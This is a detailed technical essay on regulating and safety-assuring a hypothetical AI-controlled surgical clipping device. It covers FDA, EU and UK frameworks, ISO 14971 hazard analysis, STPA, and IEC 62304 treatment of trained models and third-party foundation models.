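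It is also unclear whether the paper covers a VLA. The FDA discusses software functions, and most of its examples involve text. It defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content such as images, video, audio and text (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A clip applier's movement isn't obviously content, but RT-2 produced its movements as text, and π0's flow matching is a technique from image generation. The paper's questions on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, are the clearest link to VLAs. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that such a system can count as a medical device when it controls another one. The clipping model controls a surgical robot, so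 its maker should assume that FDA reviewers will have the paper in mind.

### Placing the clipping device on the two risk axes

The FDA discussion paper's two axes are how independently a function acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, or telling a patient how to adjust their insulin, is high risk even though the software only supplies information.

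The clipping device acts under a surgeon's supervision, and a wrong output could cause severe harm. This puts it near the top corner of the grid. It would rank higher only if it acted without supervision.

How much the surgeon's presence lowers the risk depends on timing. Lenz compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, supervision makes harm less likely because someone can catch the error. But suppose a clip closes in 0.4 seconds and the surgeon needs 0.8 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop. The surgeon can then interrupt a bad approach but not a clip that has started to close, so the device is in effect fully autonomous while the clip closes.

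The FDA similarly says that when software that gives advice directs someone's action, adding "talk to your doctor" to the output may not make it less directive. By the same logic, a line in the manual telling surgeons to supervise the device wouldn't be enough to place it at the supervised position on the axis. The company would need evidence that surgeons catch its errors in time.

A device's position on the grid doesn't determine its regulatory route. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence the agency would expect in each part of the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation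 model developers, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to set expectations for evidence.

### Competency benchmarks

The FDA bases its proposed approach to premarket testing on medical training. Examiners don't test doctors on every case they might meet, and the agency reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs that way either. It proposes testing the device against benchmarks for a set of competencies, then confirming its performance in clinical conditions. The company would run both stages on the finished device in the configuration it plans to sell. GR00T-H's suturing results would therefore be weak evidence in a submission for a clipping device built on it.

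Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. Three concern safety, four clinical proficiency, two how well performance generalises, and one agentic behaviour. Several make sense only for software that converses with people, such as empathy or coping with different accents. Others carry over well:

- Repeated runs and reworded inputs should give consistent results. π0.5's trouble with the word "lift" would count against it here.
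- The device should stay within its scope. The clipping model should refuse to start while tissue still covers the duct.
- False confidence counts as a safety failure, so a model that can't identify a structure should stop and hand over.
- An agentic system should plan within safe limits, recognise when a tool has failed, and pause for a person before irreversible actions. For the clipping device this would mean noticing an empty clip applier and waiting for approval before each cut.

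None of the ten deals with pulling too hard on tissue or misjudging depth, which are common ways for surgical policies to fail. The company would have to add its own tests for these.

The FDA also suggests that the company fix its methods and pass marks before running the benchmarks, and that the judges be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even if the judge is a language model. The agency warns that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative, too easy for current models, or contaminated, meaning that the model saw the test material in training. Contamination could easily happen here. If the developer of the general model had trained it on *ImitateCholec*, the public set of gallbladder videos, good results on those videos would be weak evidence.

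Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse people. Lenz's second criticism seems more serious. Pass marks should follow from design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write these requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For the clipping device, someone has to decide how many misplaced clips per thousand operations are acceptable, and the paper gives no method for choosing the number.

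### Five ways to confirm performance in the clinic

The FDA describes five approaches to clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The right-hand column below shows how each might apply to the clipping device.

| Approach | For software that gives advice | For the clipping device |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the software on data from past patients | Run the model on videos of past operations and compare its movements with the surgeon's |
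| Shadow deployment | Run it during care but hide its outputs | Let it compute movements during an operation while the robot ignores them |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | No direct equivalent; rehearsals on artificial organs or animals come closest |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge outputs from real cases | Surgeons judge the clip positions it proposed |
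| Prospective study | Use it in care under a study protocol, sometimes with randomisation | Let it operate on patients under an investigational device exemption |

The agency adds that a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, but the maker of the clipping device will probably still need one. In a video or a shadow run, the surgeon's movements determine the next image and the model's have no effect, so neither test can show how the model's small errors would build up or how tissue would react to them. As the simulated rabbit operations showed, a policy that closely matches an expert's movements can still be dangerous once it is in control. Shadow runs are still worth doing because they could show, at no risk to the patient, how often the model would have chosen the wrong duct in scarred or inflamed tissue, which laboratories can rarely supply.

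For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. In surgery, a panel might agree on where a clip should go, but a typical surgeon is the better comparison for injury rates, because such a surgeon would otherwise do the operation.

### Less certainty before sale in exchange for monitoring

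The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for gradual decline in performance. Other software might do some of this monitoring, but the company would have to evaluate that software too.

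Innolitics, which had proposed such a trade at an FDA advisory meeting in 2024, calls it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and costs enough to bankrupt some companies. It says monitoring would keep catching failures that no study could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to AI device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is reasonable for software whose errors a clinician can see and correct.

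Monitoring is a much weaker safeguard for a device that cuts, because a failure found this way has already injured someone, and finding it may take a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that the clipping device injured the bile duct in one of every 500 operations, and that a hospital used it 200 times a year. The hospital would see about one injury every two and a half years, which its staff could easily blame on bad luck. To notice a pattern, the company would have to pool results from many hospitals and follow patients long enough to find bile leaks that appear after they go home.

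Companies probably shouldn't count on being allowed to leave questions about effectiveness until after sale. Lenz notes that FDA guidance has long allowed data collected after sale to settle such questions, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this guidance. The new monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers.

### Information about someone else's model

A device maker that builds on another developer's foundation model may know little about how that developer trained it. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file the details with the agency in a Foundation Model Device Master File. The file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, known failures, results for different groups of patients, safety guardrails and a commitment to announce updates. FDA reviewers could read the file when a device maker cites it with the developer's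 permission, but the device maker wouldn't necessarily see it.

A Master File wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. For the clipping device, reviewers might learn from the file whether the general model had trained on gallbladder operations, and so whether a particular test was contaminated. They would learn very little about how the model behaves after further training on surgery.

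This secrecy makes a safety case that relies partly on the developer's files hard to defend, because its author can't read them to look for flaws. The company would do better to get the important facts by contract. It should also keep a fixed copy of the model, so that the developer can't change it without notice. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose and asks what would make the files useful.

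RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and that they gave competing advice. Guidance may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products. It accepted the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which let a company make certain changes without a new submission, as early as 2020. The maker of the clipping device may likewise learn more from its own meetings with the FDA than from anything the agency publishes.

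### The 2025 draft guidance on AI software in devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is more practical for someone preparing a submission now. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* describes it as a template that runs from development to the premarket submission and applies to any type of AI. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to describe the model and its intended users, explain where the training and test data came from and how they kept the two apart, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan for monitoring after sale. All of this applies to a VLA. The draft doesn't solve the problem of a controller whose own movements determine what it sees next, but describing the data would expose an important weakness, the shortage of recordings with unusual anatomy.

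It is probably still a draft. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to finish if resources allowed. Taylor reports that AI is again among the priorities for fiscal 2027.

Under Executive Order 14434, federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The FDA says both terms may appear on its pages during the transition, so searches for these documents may need to include both. The new name doesn't mean a device is more capable or belongs to a different legal category.

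### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, a private organization designated by a national government, to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The EU has no direct counterpart to the 510(k). A company can use clinical data from an equivalent device, but it must still show that its own device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.

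The clipping device could well fall into the highest class. The regulation includes in that class any active therapeutic device whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it treats the patient, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. A model that identifies the cystic duct from the camera picture and then clips it arguably fits this description. The company might respond that the surgeon has already identified the duct, but that argument would require the model to rely on the surgeon's identification instead of making its own.

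The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The developer then has further duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and in December it proposed applying them to medical devices only indirectly, through the device rules. A company has to confirm which dates and duties are in force before it plans a European submission.

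The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open models. This goes further than the FDA's Master File, which is voluntary, and gives the information to the device maker. But it is unclear whether a model that outputs robot movements counts as general-purpose under the Act.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under 2002 rules derived from older EU law, and it also accepts many devices that have passed the EU's assessment. It has no separate AI law to enforce. Since 2024 it has run a programme called AI Airlock, in which companies work with the agency on difficult regulatory questions about AI devices before seeking approval. England's health service comes closest to requiring a safety case of the kind described here. Its standard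 DCB0129 requires makers of health IT systems to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. The standard wasn't written for surgical robots, but British hospitals that buy the clipping device will already be familiar with safety cases.

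## Fixing the device's task and finding its hazards

Regulators assess a device for a stated use, and "the model can operate" is too vague to be one. The maker of the clipping device has to write down what the device will do, on which patients, and when it must stop. The maker has to do this before looking for hazards, because the hazards depend on the task. For example, closing a clip on the cystic duct is part of the operation, but closing it on the main bile duct would seriously injure the patient.

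### The intended use and operating domain

The risk management standard ISO 14971 starts from the intended use. According to van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, this statement typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the setting and the operating principle. The FDA's guidance on device software also asks whether the software replaces something a clinician would otherwise do by hand. For the clipping device, an invented statement might read:

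> During planned keyhole gallbladder removal in adults with gallstones, the device clips the cystic duct and cystic artery and cuts each between the clips. A surgeon trained on the device exposes the duct and artery, starts the device and supervises it from the console in a hospital operating theatre. A vision-language-action model chooses the movements that a surgeon would otherwise make.

The operating domain adds the conditions in which the device may act. All the details here are assumptions:

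- **Patients:** adults having a planned operation. The domain excludes anyone with an acutely inflamed gallbladder, earlier surgery in the area, or bile ducts that looked unusual on a scan.
- **Anatomy:** the surgeon has cleared at least 10 mm of the duct and the artery, and no other structure runs into the exposed end of the gallbladder.
- **Equipment:** one model each of robot, endoscope, clip applier and scissors, in the versions the company tested.
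- **Entry conditions:** the surgeon has marked both structures on the screen, the applier holds a clip, and the stop control has passed its check.
- **Stopping points:** the task ends when the device has put three clips on each structure and cut both. The device must stop earlier if blood or smoke hides a marked structure for half a second, if tissue moves more than 5 mm from its mark, if a clip is missing or crooked, if the same step fails twice, or if the surgeon takes the controls.

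It is hard to know how much detail to include in the description of a device's operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose domain includes walls and doors. Certain sensors may miss translucent ones, so the description also has to cover materials. In surgery, specifying a minimum light level might not be enough, because glare from wet tissue can hide the edge of a duct even in good light. But ten features with three possible values each already give 59,049 combinations, far too many to analyse one by one.

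Software or a person also has to check each condition. Software can check that the applier holds a clip, but the surgeon has to judge whether the gallbladder is inflamed, and a surgeon who has already set up the robot may be tempted to start the device even if it is. Under ISO 14971 this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the company has to plan for it even if it is deliberate. An instruction in the manual is therefore a weak way to exclude these patients. The company could also prevent the device from starting when the camera image looks unlike those in its tests.

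### A narrow or a broad task

The company could instead describe the task as "assisting with gallbladder removal". This would make better use of a foundation model, but the hazard analysis would have to cover every grasp, pull and burn in the operation.

A narrow task has drawbacks. The surgeon has to start the device and take back control more often, and each handoff can go wrong. Excluding inflamed gallbladders rules out difficult operations in which a good device might help most. A narrow task also makes it harder to justify using a foundation model, since SRT-H did the clipping and cutting without one in all eight gallbladders it was tested on. The company could argue that broad training helps when conditions change, as GR00T-H's suturing results suggest, but it would have to show that this holds for gallbladders.

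Starting with a narrow task still seems right, because the company can widen it as it gathers evidence. The company may also have to narrow the task further. Van Vroonhoven explains that if a risk stays too high and the benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change or abandon the device, or restrict its intended use.

However, writing down a task doesn't change the model's weights. A VLA trained on many operations may be able to grasp, burn and sew, and it outputs a movement for every picture, including pictures from outside the operating domain. If the tissue after the second cut resembles a scene from another procedure, the model might continue with that other procedure. Developers can train it to stop, but this learned behaviour may also fail in an unfamiliar scene.

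Restrictions outside the model are more dependable than those within it. Engineers can fit the robot with only the instruments the task needs and disconnect power from any that burn tissue. Ordinary software can keep the wording of every instruction fixed and end the session after the second cut. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for evidence that the system recognises when it reaches the limits of its domain, and for a plan that keeps risk low beyond them.

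### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes someone to that hazard, and harm as the resulting injury or damage.

One hazard is a clip closing on the wrong duct. This could happen if scarring has pulled the main bile duct towards the gallbladder, and the model mistakes it for the cystic duct and moves the clip applier there. The hazardous situation arises when the main bile duct is between the applier's jaws and the model is about to close them. The harm is a blocked or torn duct, which may need major surgery to repair.

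The company has to estimate how severe and how likely each harm would be. It can calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) by the probability that it then leads to harm (P2). Suppose the jaws surround the main bile duct in one of every 500 operations, so P1 is 0.002, and the surgeon stops the device in 60% of those cases, so P2 is 0.4. The probability of harm is then 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008, or eight in 10,000 operations. Milder harms need their own estimates, since a common minor injury can be a greater risk than a rare severe one.

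The company compares each risk with limits it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, it has to consider controls in a set order:

1. **Safer design.** The model could position the applier while a short routine written by engineers closes the jaws with a fixed force for a fixed time. This prevents badly closed clips, though not clips on the wrong duct.
2. **Protective measures.** A runtime monitor could block closing away from the surgeon's marks.
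3. **Information and training.** The manual could warn surgeons about scarred tissue.

The company then has to verify that each control works and doesn't create new hazards. For example, a monitor that stops the robot halfway through closing a clip could leave the clip loose. The company also has to judge the remaining risks together, because six independent hazards that each injure one patient in 1,000 would injure nearly six in 1,000 in total.

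In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion document on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. VLAs usually contain a language model, so on a plain reading the document doesn't cover the clipping device. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the document, calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because generative models also fit the document's own definition of machine learning. Companies with borderline devices will have to decide for themselves whether the document applies and justify that decision.

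NSF adds that the companion assumes models with a limited range of outputs and clear right answers, and that it rarely explains how to measure a risk. The maker of the clipping device can still use the companion's 15-row table of example hazards, which includes overtrust (users relying on a device too much), and follow the ISO (2025) draft's advice to set acceptance criteria before training the model. But it shouldn't present either step as proof that it has dealt with the model's risks.

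### Why the probability of a model's error is hard to state

Engineers can run many copies of a motor until they wear out and get a failure rate that should roughly hold in hospitals, but a learned model's error rate depends on the scenes it has to interpret. Suppose the model picks the wrong duct in one of 1,000 operations with clear anatomy and in one of 20 with scarring. At a hospital where 10% of patients have scarring, its error rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. Where 40% have scarring, the same model's error rate is about 2.1%. Rare scenes make the error rate harder to estimate, because the model probably errs most on them and they supply the least test data. Retraining can change all of these error rates.

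ISO (2020), the general guidance on ISO 14971, has a clause on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The FDA's software guidance suggests that in such cases it may be prudent to set the probability of the software failure to 1. A company that does this takes no credit for the model's reliability, even if the model usually works, and has to show that something else prevents harm.

Suppose the monitor misses one wrong closure in 100, and the surgeon is too slow to catch any of these. If we assume the model errs in every operation, we estimate a bile duct injury in 1% of operations, which is surely too high. The true rate could be even higher if the monitor and the model use the same camera, because glare that misleads the model may also mislead the monitor.

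Setting the probability of model failure to 1 makes a good model look no better than a bad one. A reasonable compromise is to assume a probability of 1 when choosing controls, then estimate the remaining risk from test results, taking their uncertainty into account.

### Unsafe commands and STPA

Many older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that might fail. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents also happen when no part has failed. The Mars Polar Lander's software was required to shut down the engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors falsely signalled a landing, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore them. The clipping device could fail in a similar way if its applier were empty. The jaws would close correctly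 without placing a clip, and the model would then cut an unclipped artery.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that are dangerous in particular conditions. Analysts first define the hazards and map who controls what. For the clipping device, the map shows the usual control loop from picture to movement, with the surgeon above it starting and stopping the model. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes similar loops in robots that surgeons drive themselves.

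The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "close the clip", they might write:

- **Not given:** the model doesn't close the second clip on the artery before cutting starts.
- **Given:** the model closes the clip while the main bile duct is between the jaws, or closes it with too little force on the correct duct.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order:** the model closes the clip before the jaws reach right across the duct, or after cutting the duct.
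- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the model opens the jaws before the clip locks, or keeps squeezing while the instrument pulls away.

Each entry should state the condition that makes the command unsafe and leave the cause for later. "The model closes the clip because it misreads the anatomy" is a poor entry because a frozen picture could lead to the same injury. Negating an entry gives a requirement, for example that the device must not close a clip while anything except the marked structure is between the jaws. The analysts keep an entry even if the design includes a safeguard, because the safeguard might fail.

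Next, they ask why each unsafe command might occur. The picture could be wrong or late, the model could misread a good picture, or the information it needs might not be available. For example, if the duct hides the far jaw from the camera, the picture can't show whether that jaw has also caught the artery. A second camera angle might solve this, but more training wouldn't.

Because people can't easily read a VLA's weights, explanations of its errors are partly guesswork. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends STPA to the process that produced the model and to the layers inside it, and applies the extended method to an automatic braking system. Examining the training process seems useful here because it could expose a vague label such as "left tube". Analysing individual layers is probably much harder in a network with billions of weights.

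In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed another clinical robot, which holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. They found that many of its hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing, and people or software misreading the system's state, not from broken components.

### Six hazards of the clipping device

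The times below are based on the earlier assumptions that the instrument tip moves at 10 mm per second and a clip closes in 0.4 seconds. The 0.3 seconds for the scissors and the other times are also assumptions.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Harm | Time available to react | Candidate control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip closes on the main bile duct | Model misreads the anatomy | Blocked or torn duct | 2 s over the last 20 mm of the approach, then 0.4 s | Monitor blocks closing away from the surgeon's marks |
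| Scissors cut a structure without secure clips | Empty applier or wrong step order | Bleeding or bile leak | 0.3 s | Scissors stay locked until a separate check finds the clips |
| Jaws open before the clip locks | Model ends the command early | Clip slips off, perhaps days later | 5 s before the next step | Routine written by engineers closes the jaws |
| Instrument pushes into tissue | Model misjudges depth | Tear or bleeding | 0.5 s from 5 mm away | Limits on speed and force |
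| Instrument moves on an old picture | Camera freezes or computer slows down | Clip or cut in the wrong place | 0.3 s for every 3 mm of error | Robot stops when a picture is late |
| Nobody controls the bleeding after the model stops | Surgeon doesn't realise that the model has stopped | Blood loss | 10 s | Clear alarm and practised handoff |

Four of these hazards develop, at least in part, faster than the surgeon's assumed reaction time of 0.8 seconds, so supervision can't be their main control. A simple solution for clipping and cutting is to make the device wait for approval first, which gives the surgeon as long as necessary to look. With six clips and two cuts, pauses of three seconds each would add only 24 seconds to the operation. Pauses wouldn't help with a sudden push into tissue, which needs an automatic limit.

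### Checking for missing hazards

Several rows in the table match failures from published tests, such as misread anatomy and wrong depth. A list of only these failures would omit any that the tests couldn't show, such as a clip slipping off a living artery.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps find hazards because it starts from the commands that the device and the surgeon can give. Analysts check each command for four kinds of unsafe control: not giving it when it is needed, giving it when it causes a hazard, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or applying it too long. If the device and the surgeon have 12 commands between them, the analysts have a table of 48 cells to fill, and they should give a reason for every cell they leave empty.

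A separate team can then use a different method. Stefanakos and colleagues combined STPA with SHARD, which examines information flow using five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Applying "late" to the camera picture reveals the old-picture hazard, which a team thinking only about clips might miss. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the real situation with the system's estimate of it at each decision, including cases where the estimate is right but the decision is wrong.

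The company could also test the analysts by giving a team the design without the test results and checking whether the team's list of hazards includes the failures found in testing. If the team misses several, it has probably missed others that nobody has seen. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts using STPA have sometimes identified the cause of an accident they hadn't heard about, when those using older methods didn't. Leveson developed STPA, so she isn't a neutral source. In a 2024 evaluation, aviation authorities found limitations as well as benefits, according to a summary in MIT's list of STPA publications.

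Language models can suggest further entries. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using these models for safety engineering. The models produced useful suggestions quickly but missed rare hazards and repeated themselves, so experts still have to check the output and look for what is missing.

### Open-ended inputs

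There is no complete list of the conditions that make a command unsafe, although Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe command provably complete. For example, a clip might close while a gallstone is inside the duct, while an old clip lies underneath it, or while fat hides a second duct. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment, and a patient's abdomen is such an environment. Broad wording such as "anything except the marked structure" covers many cases at once, but not the case where the surgeon has marked the wrong structure.

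The model outputs a series of small movements and jaw positions, which the analysts group into a single command such as "close the clip". A slow pull could tear the duct even if each movement looked harmless, so the company needs limits on the total effect of the movements, such as how far the device may stretch the duct.

For the same reason, the company shouldn't claim in the safety case that it has found every hazard. It can claim that it searched using stated methods, and that the device stops when it meets conditions outside its operating domain. The second claim needs its own tests, using scenes that the developers of the model and the monitor haven't seen.

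## Applying the software standard IEC 62304 to a learned controller

The hazard analysis gives the maker of the clipping device a list of things its software must prevent. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, covers how a company should develop and maintain that software. The standard dates from 2006, when people wrote nearly all such software by hand, and parts of it fit a learned model badly.

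The standard describes processes and sets no performance limits. According to AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition, the standard doesn't cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A company complies by carrying out every task that applies to its software, and an auditor checks this by inspecting its documents and processes. A safety case should therefore use compliance only as evidence that the company worked carefully, not as evidence that the model clips the right duct.

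### Safety classes

The company first sorts its software by the harm a failure could cause. The Johner Institute, a German medical device consultancy, summarises the three classes and the documents each requires roughly as follows.

| Class | Possible harm | What the company has to document |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or the risk is acceptable | Requirements, system tests and release |
| B | Injury, but not serious | Also the architecture, and the verification and integration of the parts |
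| C | Death or serious injury | Also the detailed design |

Serious injury includes any injury that needs surgery to prevent permanent damage, so a clip on the main bile duct qualifies. A low error rate doesn't help, because for this purpose the company has to assume that the software will fail. It can count only safeguards outside the software system, such as a motor that can't exceed a certain speed.

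The surgeon is also outside the software. The Johner Institute counts a user's check as an external safeguard if it happens before the device acts, though the company would usually need usability tests to show that the check works. Team-NB's *EN 62304:2006* (2015), a set of answers from an association of European notified bodies written before the standard's 2015 amendment, is stricter and rules out both user training and a doctor's review as reasons to lower a class. Under either position, the software that controls the clipping device's instruments belongs in class C, because pausing for approval could catch a clip on the wrong duct but not a sudden push into tissue.

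### The standard's activities for a trained model

A developer of class C software has to carry out every activity in the standard. The table shows what each activity could involve for the clipping model. Software risk management continues throughout these activities, and its results go into the company's ISO 14971 process.

| Activity | Hand-written software | The clipping model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose methods, tools and documents | Also plan how to collect and label recordings and choose among trained versions |
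| Requirements | State what the software must do | State the behaviour required in particular scenes, and what the recordings must contain |
| Architecture | Define components and their interfaces | Treat the model as one component with checked inputs and outputs |
| Detailed design | Describe how each unit works | Describe the network, training objective and settings |
| Unit verification | Test and review small pieces of code | Test the code that runs the model, and the whole model on fixed pictures |
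| Integration and system testing | Test the combined software | Test the model on its final computer, in control of the robot |
| Release | Record the version and its known faults | Record one fixed set of weights and its known weaknesses |
| Configuration management | Control versions of code and tools | Also control versions of recordings, labels, settings and the starting model |
| Maintenance and problem resolution | Find the faulty code, fix it and retest | Find the scenes that cause the error, usually retrain, and retest everything |

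The controller's weights probably fall within the standard, although a company might argue that they are data, not software. AAMI's text defines a software item as any identifiable part of a program, including "control data", and the weights determine every movement the robot makes.

**Requirements and training data.** Team-NB advises companies to write requirements that a test can clearly accept or reject, such as "Close the jaws within 0.4 seconds of the command". "Recognise the cystic duct" doesn't qualify, because nobody can describe how the duct looks in every patient. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) points out that even a specific requirement is hard to check when the model has learned its logic. According to Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, correct behaviour for such systems is often defined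 statistically. The company can still get a pass or fail result if it fixes the test in advance. For example, the model could fail if it aims at an unmarked structure in more than two of 1,000 recorded scenes (assumed figures), all from patients absent from the training data.

The model learns from recordings much of what a written specification would define for ordinary software, so the recordings need requirements too. The company might require recordings from at least 50 patients with scarred tissue, and two surgeons to label every duct. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), which is about models that inspect medical devices for defects, recommends a specification sheet for each dataset. It lists the version, the number of samples of each kind, the camera set-up, the instructions to annotators and any known sources of bias. The same sheet would work for surgical recordings if the company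 added the anatomy and the operator. Even with good recordings, the model may learn the wrong thing.

A software unit is a part of the software that the company chooses not to divide further. Treating the whole model as one unit is more honest than calling each layer a unit, because the company would have no requirement to test a layer against. Engineers can test the program that loads and runs the weights as they would any other code.

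Engineers can also test the model on fixed pictures. If they shift a picture by ten pixels, the point the model aims at should shift to match. If they supply a black picture, the model shouldn't move the instrument. These tests are easy to run and find gross errors, but they can't replace tests in which the model controls the instrument.

Detailed design is the IEC 62304 activity that fits a learned controller worst. The Johner Institute already finds it unclear what the standard requires for a unit that the company doesn't break down. A description of the network and its training would satisfy an auditor's request for a document, but nobody could use it to predict which duct the model will choose.

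*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026) proposes adding formal verification, or mathematical proof that software meets its specification, to each phase of the standard, with more proof for higher classes. This seems promising for the short routine that closes the jaws and for the scissors lock. It would help much less with the VLA, because "the right duct" has no precise specification.

**Traceability.** IEC 62304 requires less tracing than many developers of safety-critical software perform. Team-NB counts three clauses that require it, covering the links from requirements to system tests, from hazardous situations to risk controls, and from problem reports to changes. None requires a link to a line of code, so the company can complete most of the tracing even for a VLA.

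Hazardous situations are difficult to trace in a learned controller. IEC 62304 requires the company to link each one to a software item, a specific cause, a control and a test of that control. If the hazardous situation is that the main bile duct is between the instrument's jaws, the software item is the model and the cause is "misread the anatomy", which explains very little. A more useful entry would give the conditions in which the error occurred in tests, such as scarring that pulls the ducts together, and link them to a control outside the model.

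Training a model twice on the same recordings can produce different weights, because training uses random numbers and parallel processors may round sums differently. Engineers therefore can't rely on recreating a model from its stored code and data, as they usually can with an ordinary program from its source code. The company should archive the exact weights it tested, with a checksum to detect any alteration, along with everything it used to produce them.

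*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) notes that standard version management is difficult to apply directly to models and datasets. When recordings are too large for ordinary version control, *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) suggests storing a description of the source data and the code that processed it. For a surgical device, the company should probably keep the recordings as well, since a description can't help if someone later deletes the source data.

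Repeating the training is also worthwhile because it shows how much the results vary. Suppose three runs with identical data and settings produce models that choose the wrong duct in 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.1% of test scenes. The company could still release the first model, but its test results would be weak evidence of how the next model trained in the same way would perform.

Team-NB says that development tools don't need a safety class, although the company has to validate them. On that reading, the program that surgeons use to label ducts in the training data is unclassified. Because a fault in it could cause the model to clip the wrong duct, the company should test it about as strictly as class C software.

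### A purchased foundation model as SOUP

The clipping device's maker would probably start from someone else's general-purpose VLA. Medical device rules apply to a device's whole development, and *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) notes that developers of general-purpose models most likely didn't follow them. IEC 62304 calls such a component SOUP ("software of unknown provenance"). This category covers generally available software that wasn't developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records.

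Stirbu and colleagues propose treating third-party models as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), whether the device includes the model as a library, loads it as data or calls it as an online service. According to Team-NB, the device manufacturer then has the same duties as for its own software, except for detailed design and coding, plus some extra duties, such as monitoring the supplier's fault reports.

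| SOUP duty | What the company or supplier can do | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| State the required function and performance | Specify the picture size, output format, speed and success rate | That the model performs as well in unfamiliar anatomy |
| State the hardware and software it needs | List the processor, memory and software libraries | Very little |
| Review the supplier's known faults | Publish known weaknesses, such as poor depth estimates in glare | That the list includes the faults that matter in surgery |
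| Identify the exact version | Store the weights and a checksum | That a later version would behave the same way |

The list of known faults is the weakest of these. An ordinary library's list might include a function that gives the wrong date in leap years, and the company can check whether its device uses that function. A model's errors rarely have such clear limits. The supplier also has no surgical specification, so it can't easily tell which outputs are faults. If its list doesn't mention bile ducts, that is most likely because nobody tested the model on them.

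Better documents from model suppliers would help. Stirbu and colleagues want suppliers to describe the model's input data, algorithm design and output decisions, and to supply a validation dataset, if one exists, so that device makers can check that they have integrated the model correctly. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to list the main data collections they trained on. A company that starts from an open model can examine its weights but may get fewer documents, because of the Act's exception for some open models.

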